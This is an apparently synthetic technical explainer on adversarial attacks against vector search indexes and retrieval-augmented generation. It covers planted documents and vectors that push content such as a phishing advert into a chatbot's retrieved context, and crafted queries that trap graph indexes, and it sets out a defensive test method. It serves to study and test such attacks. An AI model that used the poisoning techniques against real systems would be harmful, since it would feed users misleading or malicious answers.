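# Adversarial inputs to approximate nearest-neighbour search in embedding retrieval

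## How vector search works and where an attacker can act

Vector search finds stored items by similarity of meaning or appearance instead of by shared words. A model, usually a neural network, converts each text, image or sound into a list of numbers called an embedding, or vector. Similar items get vectors that are close together. To answer a query, the system converts it with the same model and returns the stored items whose vectors are closest to the query's. Product recommendation, image matching, content moderation and chatbots that answer from a company's own documents all use vector search.

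An adversarial input is data designed to make a system fail. A vector search fails when it returns unrelated content or misses content it should have found. An attacker can craft a query or plant an item, such as a document, image or raw vector, in the collection. Whether either attack works depends on the model that produces the vectors and the data structure used to search them, and these two fail in different ways.

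### Embeddings and distance

Real embeddings have hundreds of dimensions. *The Faiss library* (2024), by Douze, Johnson and colleagues, describes Meta's open-source toolkit for vector search and uses text vectors with 768 dimensions. Two dimensions are enough to show how the comparison works. Let the query be q = (2, 1) and the collection hold three items.

| Stored item | Euclidean distance to q | Inner product with q | Cosine similarity to q |
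|---|---|---|---|
| A = (4, 2) | 2.24 | 10 | 1.00 |
| B = (2, 2) | 1.00 | 6 | 0.95 |
| C = (6, 0) | 4.12 | 12 | 0.89 |

Euclidean distance is the straight-line distance between two points, and the best match has the smallest value. The inner product multiplies the two vectors number by number and adds the results (for A, 2×4 + 1×2 = 10). Cosine similarity divides the inner product by the lengths of both vectors, so it depends only on their directions and ranges from −1 to 1. For both the inner product and cosine similarity, the best match has the largest value.

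B has the smallest Euclidean distance to the query, A has the highest cosine similarity because it points in exactly the same direction, and C has the largest inner product mainly because it is long. All three measures rank the items A, B, C if the system first scales every vector to length 1 (normalisation), because the inner product then equals the cosine similarity and the squared Euclidean distance equals 2 minus twice the cosine similarity. Without normalisation, an inner-product search favours long vectors, and anyone who can write a stored vector directly can make it as long as they like.

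### Why large systems give up exact search

Exact search compares the query with every stored vector and returns the k closest, called the top-k. It cannot miss a neighbour, but the time it takes grows in proportion to the size of the collection. Malkov and Yashunin (2016), in *Efficient and robust approximate nearest neighbor search using Hierarchical Navigable Small World*, measured 94 milliseconds for one exact query over a million 128-dimensional image vectors, and 370 milliseconds over two million 272-dimensional vectors. Chen, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Poisoning the Neighborhood*, found that exact search over 500,000 documents took 70.5 milliseconds, while an approximate index took 0.7. Seventy milliseconds is tolerable for one user, but at the same rate a query over fifty million documents would take about seven seconds, and a busy service answers many queries at once.

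Exact methods that divide the space into a tree and rule out whole branches speed up search in low dimensions, but Douze and colleagues note that in high dimensions they are no faster than comparing the query with every vector. Memory is also a constraint. According to *NemoANN* (2026), a paper on searching from solid-state disks, a billion 128-dimensional vectors need about 768 GB when each is stored with links to 64 neighbours.

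Large systems therefore use an approximate index, a data structure that finds close vectors quickly by examining only some of those stored, so it sometimes misses the closest. Engineers measure this with recall@k, the share of the true k nearest neighbours that the index returns. Douze and colleagues estimate that skipping vectors starts to matter at around 10,000 vectors. Below that, exact search is usually fast enough, and a system that uses it has no approximate index to attack.

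### Walking a graph: HNSW and DiskANN

Many production systems store their vectors as a graph. Each vector is a node with links to a limited number of other vectors, most of them nearby, and a search follows links towards the query.

Malkov and Yashunin introduced HNSW (hierarchical navigable small world), which stacks several such graphs in layers. The bottom layer holds every vector. HNSW also randomly assigns each vector to zero or more higher layers, with exponentially decreasing probability, so the top layers hold a few vectors with long links between them.

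The search starts at a fixed entry point in the top layer, computes the distance from the query to each of that vector's neighbours, moves to the closest, and repeats until no neighbour is closer than the current vector. It then does the same in each layer below, starting from the vector it last reached, until it gets to the bottom layer. There, a greedy search often gets stuck at a vector that is closer to the query than its neighbours are but isn't the closest overall, so the search keeps a list of the best vectors found so far, whose length is set by ef_search. At each step it takes the closest vector whose neighbours it hasn't checked and computes the distance from the query to each of those neighbours. A neighbour joins the list if there is room, or replaces the furthest entry if it is closer to the query. The search stops when the closest candidate whose neighbours are unchecked is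 further from the query than the furthest entry on the list, and it returns the k closest entries.

The search computes the query's distance to a vector only if it expands a node that links to that vector. If the bottom-layer search expands 100 vectors with 64 links each, it computes at most 6,400 distances. In a collection of a million vectors, more than 99% are therefore never compared with the query and cannot be returned, even if some are close to it.

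Whether a search can reach a vector depends heavily on the links. When HNSW inserts a vector, it finds candidate neighbours with the same kind of search it uses for queries. To spread the links in different directions, it skips any candidate that lies closer to an already chosen neighbour than to the new vector. Each vector also has a maximum number of links. When a new link would exceed that limit, the index trims the list, which can remove a link in one direction while leaving the opposite one. A vector can therefore have outgoing links but few incoming ones, which makes it hard to reach even from nearby.

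A higher ef_search makes the search explore more of the graph, which takes longer. Apache Doris, an analytical database whose HNSW index runs on Faiss code, sets it to 32 by default. In its developers' test on a million image vectors, raising it from 32 to 96 with the other settings fixed increased recall@100 from 0.75 to 0.93. Chen and colleagues list Azure AI Search, Amazon OpenSearch Service, Elasticsearch and MongoDB Vector Search among the products that use HNSW.

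Microsoft's DiskANN uses a single-layer graph, and its search resembles the bottom-layer stage of HNSW. As Indyk and Xu (2023) describe it in *Worst-case Performance of Popular Approximate Nearest Neighbor Search Implementations*, the search begins at some start vector and keeps a queue of length L until it has expanded all of the L closest vectors found so far. Without upper layers, the long jumps have to come from links within the single layer. When DiskANN chooses links for a vector v, it discards a candidate only if an already chosen neighbour is closer to that candidate than v is by more than a factor α, typically 2. HNSW in effect uses α = 1, so DiskANN keeps more long links.

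The name refers to the solid-state disk that holds the full vectors and links, while memory holds only compressed copies of the vectors. *PipeANN-Filter* (2026) describes a search that fetches the closest candidate's record from disk, estimates the distances to its neighbours from the compressed copies, and picks the next candidate. At the end, the search re-ranks the vectors it fetched by their exact distances. It can therefore miss a close vector if no link on its path leads there, or if the compressed copy makes the vector look too far away to be worth a disk read.

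*DiskANN* (2019) reports that, with this layout, one machine with 64 GB of memory searched a billion vectors at more than 5,000 queries a second, with a mean latency under 3 milliseconds. Microsoft now runs DiskANN inside Azure Cosmos DB, with one index per partition of the data (*Cost-Effective, Low Latency Vector Search with Azure Cosmos DB*, 2025), and has put it into public preview in Azure SQL Database (Microsoft, 2025).

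### Clusters, codes and buckets

An inverted file index (IVF) groups the vectors into clusters before any query arrives and stores each cluster as a list. The search compares the query with every cluster centre, opens the lists for the nearest few centres, and computes distances to the vectors in them. In Faiss, nlist sets the number of clusters and nprobe sets the number of lists to open.

Suppose a million vectors fall into 1,000 clusters of equal size, and the search opens 10 of them. It computes 1,000 distances to cluster centres and 10,000 to stored vectors, and skips the other 990,000 vectors. In general, the search makes K + P × N/K comparisons for N vectors, K clusters and P opened clusters. For a million vectors and P = 10, the minimum is about 6,300 comparisons, near K = 3,160. Real clusters differ in size, which raises the average.

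The weak point is the border between clusters, where a query and its nearest neighbour can fall on opposite sides. Jégou, Douze and Schmid (2011) found in *Product Quantization for Nearest Neighbor Search* that this happens often, so they search several lists. Neighbours in unsearched lists are, in their words, "definitely lost", however precise the search is within the other lists.

Product quantization, from the same paper, shrinks the vectors without skipping any. It cuts each vector into parts, say eight, and replaces each part with the number of the closest entry in a small codebook for that part. With 256 entries per codebook, each part takes one byte, so a 128-dimensional vector shrinks from 512 bytes to 8. *AlayaLaser* (2026) gives a toy example in which the code "01 10 11 00" stands for four parts, each pointing to one of four entries.

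At query time, the system computes the 2,048 squared distances between the query's eight parts and the codebook entries once. It then estimates the squared distance from the query to a stored vector by adding eight of them.

When product quantization is used alone, the search compares the query with every stored code and none of the original vectors. Two items with the same code get the same estimated distance from every query, even if one is a good match and the other is not. Jégou and colleagues show that the error in any estimated distance is at most the distance between the stored vector and its codebook approximation, and that the estimates are too low on average. Many systems correct some of these errors by re-ranking a shortlist with the original vectors, but re-ranking cannot recover an item that is not on the shortlist.

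Engineers often combine the two methods. An IVF-PQ index searches a few clusters and reads the codes inside them. The codes usually record each vector's offset from its cluster centre, which is more accurate than coding the whole vector. Google's ScaNN library works this way. The vector database Milvus uses Faiss as one of its core engines. Pinecone, a commercial vector database, was first built on Faiss, but its developers later rewrote the engine.

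Locality-sensitive hashing (LSH) assigns vectors to buckets by a random rule that tends to put close vectors together. *On the adversarial robustness of Locality-Sensitive Hashing in Hamming space* (Kapralov, Makarov and Sohler, 2024) analyses a version that works on strings of bits. Each hash function reads k randomly chosen positions, and strings that agree on all of them share a bucket. The index keeps L such functions, each with its own set of buckets, and compares the query only with strings that share at least one bucket with it.

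For 128-bit strings with k = 20 and L = 10, a string that differs from the query in 8 bits shares its bucket under any one hash function with probability (1 − 8/128)²⁰, or about 0.28. Over ten functions, the chance of sharing at least one bucket rises to about 96%. For a string that differs in half its bits, that chance is about 1 in 100,000. The index compares the query only with strings that share a bucket with it, so it skips nearly all distant strings, but in this example it also misses about one in 25 of the strings that differ in 8 bits.

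That 96% is an average over the random choice of bit positions, for a query that does not depend on those positions. The usual guarantee does not cover someone who chooses each query based on the answers to earlier ones.

The name LSH is ambiguous, which can mislead anyone auditing a system. In Faiss, the index type IndexLSH turns each number of a vector into one bit and then compares the query's code with every stored code. It loses precision, as product quantization does, but it has no buckets, so a search cannot miss a vector by looking in the wrong one.

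### From a wrong retrieval to a wrong answer

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a language model answers questions using documents that a search retrieves. The system embeds the user's question, fetches the top-k passages, and puts their text in the model's prompt with the question. Chen and colleagues name Microsoft 365 Copilot, GitHub Copilot and Amazon Bedrock among the products that use RAG.

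*Can You Trust the Vectors in Your Vector Database?* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks a recipe assistant for the key ingredients of apple pie. With a clean collection, the search returns passages about sliced apples, sugar, butter and pastry, and the model repeats them. If an attacker has planted records that advertise a phishing site, and those records are closer to the query vector than the recipes are, the advertisement fills the top-k. The model can still use its training, but it doesn't receive the passages that the search left out.

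To change the answer, an attacker must therefore get the planted text into the top-k and then get the model to act on it. The second step can fail when genuine passages appear alongside the planted one, or when the model ignores text unrelated to the question. A system that only displays search results has no second step at which the attack can fail.

### What an attacker can control

An attacker can most easily control the query, since anyone with access to the search box can send one. In a private chatbot, a crafted query mostly spoils the attacker's own results. It matters more where the results affect other people. Douze and colleagues describe content moderation systems that store embeddings of images that human reviewers have marked as violations, and search them for matches to each new upload. The uploader supplies the query and gains if the search finds no match. Kapralov and colleagues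 raise a similar concern about classifiers that give a new item the label of its nearest stored neighbour.

The next place an attacker can act is the text or image of a stored item. Collections that add material from web pages, support tickets or third-party feeds take in whatever outsiders put there. The attacker in Chen and colleagues' study can only place a few documents in public sources that the target may later index. This attacker knows that the system uses HNSW, but not its settings, its embedding model or the questions users will ask. Such an attacker controls a document's vector only indirectly, by choosing the words that the embedding model converts.

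An attacker is in the strongest position when they control the stored vector itself, which does not always require a break-in. Li and colleagues point out that sites such as Hugging Face, a public host for models and datasets, offer ready-made collections of texts paired with computed embeddings, and that developers load these into their databases assuming that each vector represents its text. The database does not enforce this. An attacker who publishes an altered copy can pair any text with any vector, including one in a region where no real text would be embedded, or one that makes the item a hub, meaning that it is among the nearest neighbours of unusually many other items.

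Recomputing every embedding from its text removes this third position and takes one pass through the model. It does not protect against planted text.

### Index errors and embedding errors

Douze and colleagues describe an "embedding contract" between the two parts of a vector search system. The embedding model must produce vectors whose distances fit the task, and the index must return results as close as possible to those of exact search on these vectors. Running exact search on the same vectors shows which part caused a wrong result. If exact search returns the right result, the fault is an index error. If it returns the same wrong result, the vectors of unrelated items are too close together, and the fault is an embedding error.

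A crafted query can exploit a weakness in the index, such as a gap in the graph, a cluster border or an unlucky set of buckets. It can also exploit the model, if it is an image or text that the model places next to something unrelated. A planted vector usually produces an embedding error even if the model has worked perfectly, because exact search compares the query with the stored vector without checking whether the model produced it.

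To be retrieved, planted text must be embedded closer to the query than competing documents, but HNSW scores only the documents its graph walk reaches. A gap in the graph that makes the search miss a genuine document can therefore make it miss a planted one too. Replacing an approximate index with an exact one removes every index error, but it may also return planted documents that the graph search had missed.

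## Setting up a test that separates index errors from embedding errors

A useful test makes two comparisons for every query. It sets the approximate index against exact search on the same vectors, and it sets the collection as it stands against the same collection without the items that someone may have planted. The steps, in order:

1. Write down who can send queries, who can add items, and whether they add text or raw vectors.
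2. Choose the test queries, and freeze a copy of the vectors, the index and its settings.
3. Run each query through the index and through exact search.
4. Remove the suspected planted items, rebuild the index, and run both searches again.
5. Have a judge label each returned item as related or unrelated to the query.
6. Sort the queries by outcome and compute the measures defined below.

### Who can act, and which queries to test

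When only staff can add items, the tester can concentrate on crafted queries. A collection that includes web pages also needs tests with planted text, and one that loads precomputed embeddings needs tests with planted vectors.

The query set needs some questions that the attacker has not seen, because reusing the attack's own queries can overstate its success. Chen and colleagues ran an attack that builds its planted documents around known queries. In collections of 10,000 and 100,000 documents, it put at least one planted document in the results for 100% of those queries. For other questions on the same topics, the rate was 90.8% in the smaller collection and 9.6% in the larger one.

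The ordinary queries should come from the system's own log. In *Per-Query Recall Guarantees for Approximate Nearest Neighbor Search in Dynamic Vector Databases*, Loh and Lee (2026) tuned several indexes to an average recall of 0.99, using stored vectors as stand-ins for queries. When they then ran real queries, such as text searches for images, 51.4% to 99.6% of them had recall below 0.99 at k = 100. When they tuned on 1,000 real queries instead, 4.5% to 18.7% of queries still fell below 0.99 on the indexes that reached the target average.

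### Judging what is unrelated

A person or model has to read the query and the item to judge whether they are unrelated, because in an embedding error the distance between them is misleading.

Kuffo, Tsakalidou and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic Recall for Vector Search*, show how to do this at modest cost. For each of 250 general-knowledge questions, they used exact search to find the 100 nearest passages in a collection of 8.83 million, then had Gemini 2.5 label each passage for relevance. About 40% of the questions had 15 or fewer relevant passages, and three had none. Some unrelated items in a long result list are therefore normal, and counting each one as a failure would report far too many failures. A workable rule is that a query passes if its top-k contains at least one related item and no suspected planted item.

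Judges disagree on borderline cases. A second model, Claude Haiku 4.5, gave the same label as Gemini in 91.1% of cases on a sample of 100 queries. For a question about when the weather is warm in Thailand, Gemini accepted a passage describing the country as tropical for most of the year, while Claude rejected it because it gave no specific time. The tester should write a rule for such cases before the runs and hide from the judge which search returned the item.

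Human labels already exist for some public collections. In *On the Interplay Between Graph Quality, Traversal Strategies, and Performance of ANN Retrieval Methods*, Kulkarni, MacAvaney and colleagues (2025) used 43 queries, each with about 215 passages graded by annotators at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. They kept the embedding model fixed and lowered the quality of the HNSW graph by reducing ef_construction, the number of candidates the index considers when it links a new vector. They scored the top ten results with nDCG@10, which rewards relevant items near the top and has a maximum of 1. With ef_search at 64, the score fell from 0.611 to 0.354. The vectors did not change, so the index caused the drop.

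### Running the searches

Exact search must use the original vectors, the same similarity measure and the same filters as the live system. Scanning compressed codes or re-ranking a shortlist is not exact search.

Exact search is fast enough for this test because no user is waiting for the results. At the speed Chen and colleagues measured, 300 exact queries take 21 seconds over 500,000 documents and about 35 minutes over 50 million.

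For step 4, a tester with no particular suspects can leave out one outside source at a time. The tester has to rebuild a graph index each time rather than just mark items as deleted, because a planted vector may have taken link slots that would otherwise have joined genuine vectors. HNSW assigns vectors to layers at random, so two builds from identical data can return different results. Building each version several times shows how much of a difference between versions is due to chance.

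Testing whether planted text changed a RAG system's answer takes one more run. In *Prevented is Not Protected*, Dahal and Xiong (2026) removed the planted passages from the model's prompt, kept the others in the same order without adding replacements, and generated the answer again. If the attacker's answer disappears, it depended on the planted text. Searching the collection again without the planted passages is a different test, because it also brings back the genuine passages they had pushed out.

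### Reading the outcomes

The table applies the pass rule to each query.

| Index, full collection | Exact search, full collection | Exact search, suspects removed | What it points to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass | Pass | Pass | No failure on this query |
| Fail | Pass | Pass | Index error |
| Fail | Fail | Pass | Embedding error caused by the suspected items |
| Fail | Fail | Fail | Embedding error without their help, or nothing related in the collection |
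| Pass | Fail | Pass | The index missed a planted item that exact search returns |
| Pass | Fail | Fail | The nearest items are unrelated, and the index happened to return a related one from further away |

No other combination can occur. If exact search passes on the full collection, its top-k contains no suspected item, so removing the suspects leaves that top-k unchanged.

The table leaves out the rebuilt index, which helps explain two cases. If only the index failed, a rebuilt index that passes every time suggests that the planted items had damaged the graph, while one that still fails has a gap of its own. If the suspected items caused an embedding error and the rebuilt index still fails, the query has both an embedding error and an index error.

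For cases in the fourth row, someone has to check whether the collection holds a related item. If it does, the model placed that item too far from the query, and no index setting will retrieve it.

The run without the suspect documents also keeps a tester from blaming them for failures that would have happened anyway. Sung, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability Stress Testing of RAG Retrieval under Query-Relevant Corpus Poisoning*, planted five documents for each of 300 scientific claims and searched with a mixture of word matching and vectors. Every claim then had a planted document in its top ten, and 45.3% of claims had no genuine evidence there. But 33.7% had none even before the attack, so the planted documents raised the share by only about 12 percentage points.

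### The measures and their formulas

Let n be the number of test queries. For a query q, let A(q) be the k items the index returns and E(q) the k items exact search returns from the same collection. Let P be the set of planted items, and let aᵢ and eᵢ be the distances from q to the i-th item in A(q) and E(q), respectively.

- recall@k for one query = |A(q) ∩ E(q)| / k
- approximation ratio for one query = (a₁/e₁ + a₂/e₂ + … + aₖ/eₖ) / k
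- retrieval success rate = (number of queries for which A(q) contains an item of P) / n
- occupancy = (total number of places in the top-k lists held by items of P) / (k × n)
- answer success rate = (number of queries whose final answer says what the attacker wanted) / n

Suppose four queries with k = 10 return 10, 1, 1 and 0 planted items, and only the first answer repeats the attacker's claim. The retrieval success rate is 75%, the occupancy 30% and the answer success rate 25%.

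Measuring recall requires two precautions. The first is to handle ties, which matter when a collection contains duplicates. Loh and Lee count a returned item as correct if it is as far from the query as the k-th true neighbour. The second is to compute the exact results on the same collection that the index searches. Li and colleagues instead scored searches of attacked databases against results from the clean one, and on one dataset even exact search fell from 100% to 6.34%. Exact search always has a recall of 1 under the formula above, so this drop is an embedding error. HNSW fell from 94.12% to 4.57% on the same data, so almost none of its drop came from the index.

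The approximation ratio is 1 for a perfect result and grows as the returned items lie further out. Dimitropoulos and Mamoulis (2026), in *ANN Search*, propose its inverse as a replacement for recall, because a search can miss the listed neighbours and return others that are just as good. When they artificially lowered recall@100 to 0.4 on four sets of labelled images, the share of returned images with the right label barely changed. Their argument is fair for ordinary search quality, but the measure is too forgiving for a security test. In one collection of image vectors, Loh and Lee found that for 92% of queries, the 100 nearest items all lay within 1.1 times the distance of the nearest. A search there could miss the one image that a moderator needs and still have a ratio of at most 1.1.

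The meaning of "attack success rate" varies by paper. In *Poisoning Retrieval Corpora by Injecting Adversarial Passages* (2023) and in Li and colleagues' work, it is the retrieval success rate, so a figure of 99% does not show what a language model answered. *SilentRetrieval* (2026) reports three versions, all based on the answer: whether the target text appears, whether a judge model finds that the answer endorses it, and whether the endorsement persists across three rephrasings of the question. *ToxicRAG* (2026) also requires that the system did not give the attacker's answer before the attack.

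The scoring method changes the result. Dahal and Xiong scored the same 100 saved answers in two ways. Text matching gave 60 attack successes, but judging whether each answer endorsed the false claim gave 35, because text matching also counts answers that mention the claim only to reject it. With a defence called TrustRAG switched on, text matching still gave 60, which made the defence appear useless, but judging endorsement gave 11.

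Retrieval counts can mislead in a similar way if the tester plants items for many queries at once. In one of Sung and colleagues' runs, 80.5% of queries returned a document planted for them, but 96.6% returned a document planted for any of the queries. A report should state which of the two it counts.

*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) discusses attempts to make chatbots break their rules. It argues that two success rates are comparable only if they estimate the same quantity and measure it validly. The number of attempts is easy to overlook, but an attack with a 10% chance of working on one try has a 65% chance of working at least once in ten independent tries.

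### What an average hides

An index with an average recall of 0.95 may miss one neighbour in twenty on every query, which few users would notice. It may instead find every neighbour for 95% of queries and, for the other 5%, return nothing that exact search would have returned.

In *Towards Robustness*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tuned DiskANN and ScaNN to the same average recall@10 of 0.9 on 8.8 million text passages. DiskANN found all ten true neighbours for 76.6% of queries but none for 4.8%, while ScaNN found at least one for 99.1%. A question-answering system gave correct answers slightly more often with ScaNN (0.758) than with DiskANN (0.740).

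They propose Robustness-δ@K, the share of queries whose recall is at least δ. In the 0.95 example, Robustness-0.5 is 100% for the first index and 95% for the second. The tester chooses δ to suit the application. A percentile is a poorer guide because it ignores how low recall falls beyond the cutoff. The 95th-percentile recall was 0.7 for DiskANN and 0.6 for ScaNN, even though DiskANN failed completely more often.

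The shares also change as the collection is updated. Loh and Lee tuned an HNSW index to an average recall of 0.99, then replaced a tenth of the data five times without retuning. The share of queries with recall below 0.99 rose from 11.1% to 16.7%. The tester therefore has to repeat the test after large updates.

### How little random queries prove

If 300 random queries all pass, the test rules out, at 95% confidence, only failure rates above about 1%. With a true failure rate of p, the chance that all 300 pass is (1 − p)³⁰⁰, which equals 5% when p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300), or 0.99%. A service that answers 100,000 queries a day could still fail on nearly 1,000 of them. When n queries all pass, the upper limit on the failure rate is roughly 3/n, so showing a rate below 0.1% takes about 3,000 queries without a failure.

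Small samples also make it hard to compare attacks. If 35 out of 100 answers endorse the attacker's claim, the 95% interval for the true rate runs from about 26% to 45%, so another attack that scores 42 out of 100 is not clearly stronger.

All of this assumes that the test queries are a random sample of the queries the system will receive, but an attacker chooses queries deliberately. If one query in a million fails, 300 random queries have a 0.03% chance of including such a case, but an attacker who finds one can send it as often as they like. Indyk and Xu constructed data on which popular graph indexes fail, and an attacker can defeat LSH by choosing queries based on earlier answers. A random sample may not reveal either weakness.

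This limit also applies to indexes with a stronger guarantee for each query. Loh and Lee built an index that keeps the probability of falling below a chosen recall under a chosen bound for every query, whatever distribution it comes from. That probability is over the random choice of a secret rotation of the vectors. Attackers who see the rotation or the stored codes can choose queries that are certain to fail.

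Crafted queries therefore need a separate entry in the test report. Their failure rate has little meaning because it depends on how hard the tester searched. The entry should give the method, the number of attempts, what the tester knew about the index and the model, and every failure found. If the tester found none, that is evidence only about that method and amount of effort.

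## Crafted queries against graph indexes

A graph search finds the true neighbour if some route to it keeps getting closer to the query. It fails when every route passes through a vector that is further from the query than many others the search has already found. The search leaves that vector until last, and if its candidate list is full, it drops the vector and never reaches the true neighbour, however close that neighbour is to the query.

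Such a search stops at a point called a local minimum, and an attacker who knows where one is can place a query beside it. The failure is easiest to follow in two dimensions, where a reader can check the distances by hand.

### A trap on a flat plane

Indyk and Xu designed a collection of a million points to defeat DiskANN. Nearly all the points lie in three square blocks, with neighbouring points 1 apart. The positions depend on a length l, which is 1% of the number of points, or 10,000 here. The query q is at (−0.4l, 0) and its nearest neighbour a is at (0, 0.1l).

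| Part | Points | Corner nearest to q | Distance from q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer a | 1, plus 4 beside it | (0, 0.1l) | 4,123 |
| Block P | 100,000 | (−l, 0) | 6,000 to about 6,320 |
| Block P′ | 100,000 | (0, l) | 10,770 or more |
| Block M | 800,000 | (−1.2l, 1.2l) | 14,422 or more |

The distance from q to a is √(0.4² + 0.1²) × l, or 0.412l. The nearest corner of P is 0.6l away, so the wrong answers there are about 1.46 times as far from the query as the right one.

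Suppose that DiskANN keeps a list of 100 candidates.

1. The search starts at the stored point closest to the average of the whole collection. Here that is the corner of M, 14,422 from the query.
2. Links lead it into P. Any point of P′ that it has come across waits on the list, at a distance of at least 10,770.
3. The search moves through P towards the corner at (−l, 0). Every point of P is closer to q than any point of P′, so points of P fill all 100 places and push the others off.
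4. None of these 100 points links to anything closer to q. The search stops, and its top five all come from the corner of P.

Points in P have no link to a because of how the index builds the graph. When it inserts a, it looks for neighbours with the same greedy search. The nearest corner of P′ is 9,000 from a and the nearest corner of P is 10,050 away, so the search ends up in P′ and a gets its links there. The line y = −x separates the places closer to P's corner from those closer to the corner of P′, and q lies on P's side.

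The search therefore has to go through all 100,000 points of P before it reaches a in P′, which takes a list as long as a tenth of the collection. The factor can also be larger than 1.46, because q and a can be almost at the same point, on opposite sides of the line, if the blocks are small compared with the gaps between them. When Indyk and Xu scaled their collections and moved the two points closer together, the average approximation ratio stayed very high until the list reached a tenth of the collection.

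### What ten indexes did with it

Indyk and Xu ran the developers' code for DiskANN, HNSW and NSG, a single-layer graph index used at Alibaba. They tried 20 collection sizes from 100,000 to 2 million points and set the list length to between 1% and 50% of the collection. They added the four points beside the point a so that the query had five clear nearest neighbours, and averaged recall@5 over ten runs.

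In most cases, DiskANN found none of the five nearest neighbours until the search list reached about 10% of the collection, where recall jumped from 0 to 1. The HNSW and NSG tests used a variant of the dataset with 4,400 extra points per million, arranged in thin chains that connect the blocks. At most collection sizes, neither index reached good recall with a list shorter than about 10% of the collection. For comparison, the default list size in Apache Doris is 32, which is about 0.003% of a million vectors.

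They then tested seven more graph indexes with the list fixed at 10% of the collection.

| Index | Average recall@5 | Collection |
|---|---|---|
| DiskANN | 0.00 | Three blocks |
| NSW | 0.02 | Blocks joined by chains |
| SPTAG-KDT | 0.02 | Six-dimensional variant |
| NGT | 0.05 | Three blocks |
| HNSW | 0.10 | Blocks joined by chains |
| EFANNA | 0.12 | Six-dimensional variant |
| SSG | 0.16 | Blocks joined by chains |
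| NSG | 0.27 | Blocks joined by chains |
| DPG | 0.37 | Blocks joined by chains |
| KGraph | 0.42 | Blocks joined by chains |

The table does not rank the indexes, because they were tested on different collections. Also, 10% is the size of block P, so the figures were taken where recall changes sharply. SPTAG-KDT and EFANNA choose their starting points with a tree, and the six-dimensional variant has four extra coordinates that make the tree choose starting points inside P. An index that does well on one collection may therefore still fail on another designed for it. Indyk and Xu stress that the same indexes do well on standard benchmarks.

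### A guarantee, and its price

DiskANN normally picks a vector's links from the limited set of candidates that a greedy search finds. A "slow preprocessing" variant considers every other vector in the collection. Indyk and Xu prove that greedy search on the resulting graph gets close to the nearest neighbour of any query, even with a search list of length 1.

The proof rests on how the build discards links. If a vector v has no link to a, then v links to some other vector that is at least α times closer to a than v is. Let D be the distance from the query to its nearest neighbour a, and let dᵢ be the distance from the query to the vector that the search has reached after i steps. That vector is at most dᵢ + D from a, because the path by way of the query has that length. So it links either to a itself or to a vector within (dᵢ + D)/α of a, and that vector is at most D further from the query.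 Since the search moves to the closest linked vector,

dᵢ₊₁ ≤ (dᵢ + D)/α + D.

With α = 2, D = 1 and a start 100 away, the limits for the next five steps are 51.5, 27.3, 15.1, 9.1 and 6.0, and they keep falling towards 3. In general, the limits approach (α+1)/(α−1) times D. With α = 1, as in HNSW and NSG, the formula gives dᵢ + 2D, which allows the search to make no progress, so the proof does not cover those indexes.

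This guarantee holds for all queries at once, so it holds even in the game defined by *Efficient Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Approximate Nearest Neighbor Search* (2026), where a strong attacker chooses the dataset, then picks each query after seeing the answers to all earlier ones.

At the usual α = 2, though, the guarantee allows an answer three times as far away as the right one, so a search that returned the corner of P, at 1.46 times the distance, would still satisfy it. Ruling out that answer requires an α above 5.4. The limit on the work per step grows with (4α)ᵈ, where d is the doubling dimension, a measure of how many dimensions the data effectively fill. At α = 2 and d = 10 this factor is just over a billion, and the theorem gives no better limit than comparing the query with every vector. A better proof cannot lower the distance ratio of (α+1)/(α−1), because Indyk and Xu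 give an arrangement of n + 2 points on which the search scans n of them before it finds anything closer than that multiple of the right distance.

On the three-block collection, the slowly built graph found the exact neighbour in at most two steps, much better than its guarantee. But a simple implementation of the slow build takes time proportional to the cube of the number of points, and Indyk and Xu stopped at 100,000 points because larger collections took several hundred hours. At the speed Chen and colleagues measured, an exact search over 100,000 documents takes about 14 milliseconds, so exact search is usually practical wherever the slow build is.

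### Data that defeat every graph

Better link selection cannot remove the problem in general. Daliri, Daneshvaramoli and colleagues prove in *On Worst-Case Guarantees for Graph-Based Vector Search* (2026) that for some high-dimensional collections, greedy search fails on every possible graph, whatever the starting point and stopping rule. The result extends to HNSW's layers and to cosine similarity.

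One collection that makes graph search slow consists of vectors at right angles to one another, each longer than the last, such as (1,0,0,0), (0,2,0,0), (0,0,3,0) and (0,0,0,4). Each query is a copy of a stored vector, the target. The squared distance between two of the vectors is the sum of their squared lengths, so whichever one is the target, the shortest of the others is always the closest, then the next shortest. From the fourth vector, the other three lie at squared distances of 17, 20 and 25. From the third, the first two lie at 10 and 13, and the fourth at 25. Because these distances don't indicate where the target is, the search expands vectors in the same order for every target until it finds the right one. For at least three quarters of the stored vectors, it must compute distances to at least a quarter of the collection. Accepting approximate answers does not help, because an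 approximate answer must lie within a fixed multiple of the nearest distance, which is 0, so only the target qualifies.

The proof uses ordinary queries on unusual data. It needs as many dimensions as there are vectors, so it does not cover a million text embeddings with 768 dimensions, which cannot all be at right angles. For random points in far fewer dimensions, Daliri and colleagues show the weaker result that a search stopping at the first step without progress needs roughly √n distance computations in the worst case. The theorem still limits what an index designer can promise. *HENN* (2025) describes a layered graph with provably short query time and good results on adversarial datasets, but such a proof has to depend on the dimension of the data or some other restriction.

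Daliri and colleagues avoid the obstacle by adding routing points to the graph, which guide the search but never appear in the results. They prove that a graph with such points can match the kind of guarantee that LSH gives. In a simpler experiment, they added cluster centres to a DiskANN graph over word vectors, with the number of centres equal to 5% of the collection size. The search reached the same recall@1 with about 25% fewer distance computations, but recall@100 did not improve.

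### Moving the query over real data

Indyk and Xu designed the data together with the query and left open whether adversarial queries could have the same effect on a real dataset. Two years later, in *Challenges and Opportunities of Graph-Based Algorithms for Similarity Search*, Indyk (2025) still described the correctness and guarantees of HNSW, NSG and DiskANN as poorly understood.

The closest available answer comes from research on benchmarks. *Evaluating and Generating Query Workloads for High Dimensional Vector Similarity Search* (Ceccarello, Levchenko and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that keeps a real dataset fixed and moves the query until it becomes hard. The method measures difficulty by relative contrast, the average distance from the query to all stored vectors divided by the distance to its k-th nearest neighbour. A value near 1 means that the nearest neighbours hardly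 stand out from the rest. At each step, the method computes the direction in which the contrast falls fastest and moves the query that way, stopping when the contrast reaches a target.

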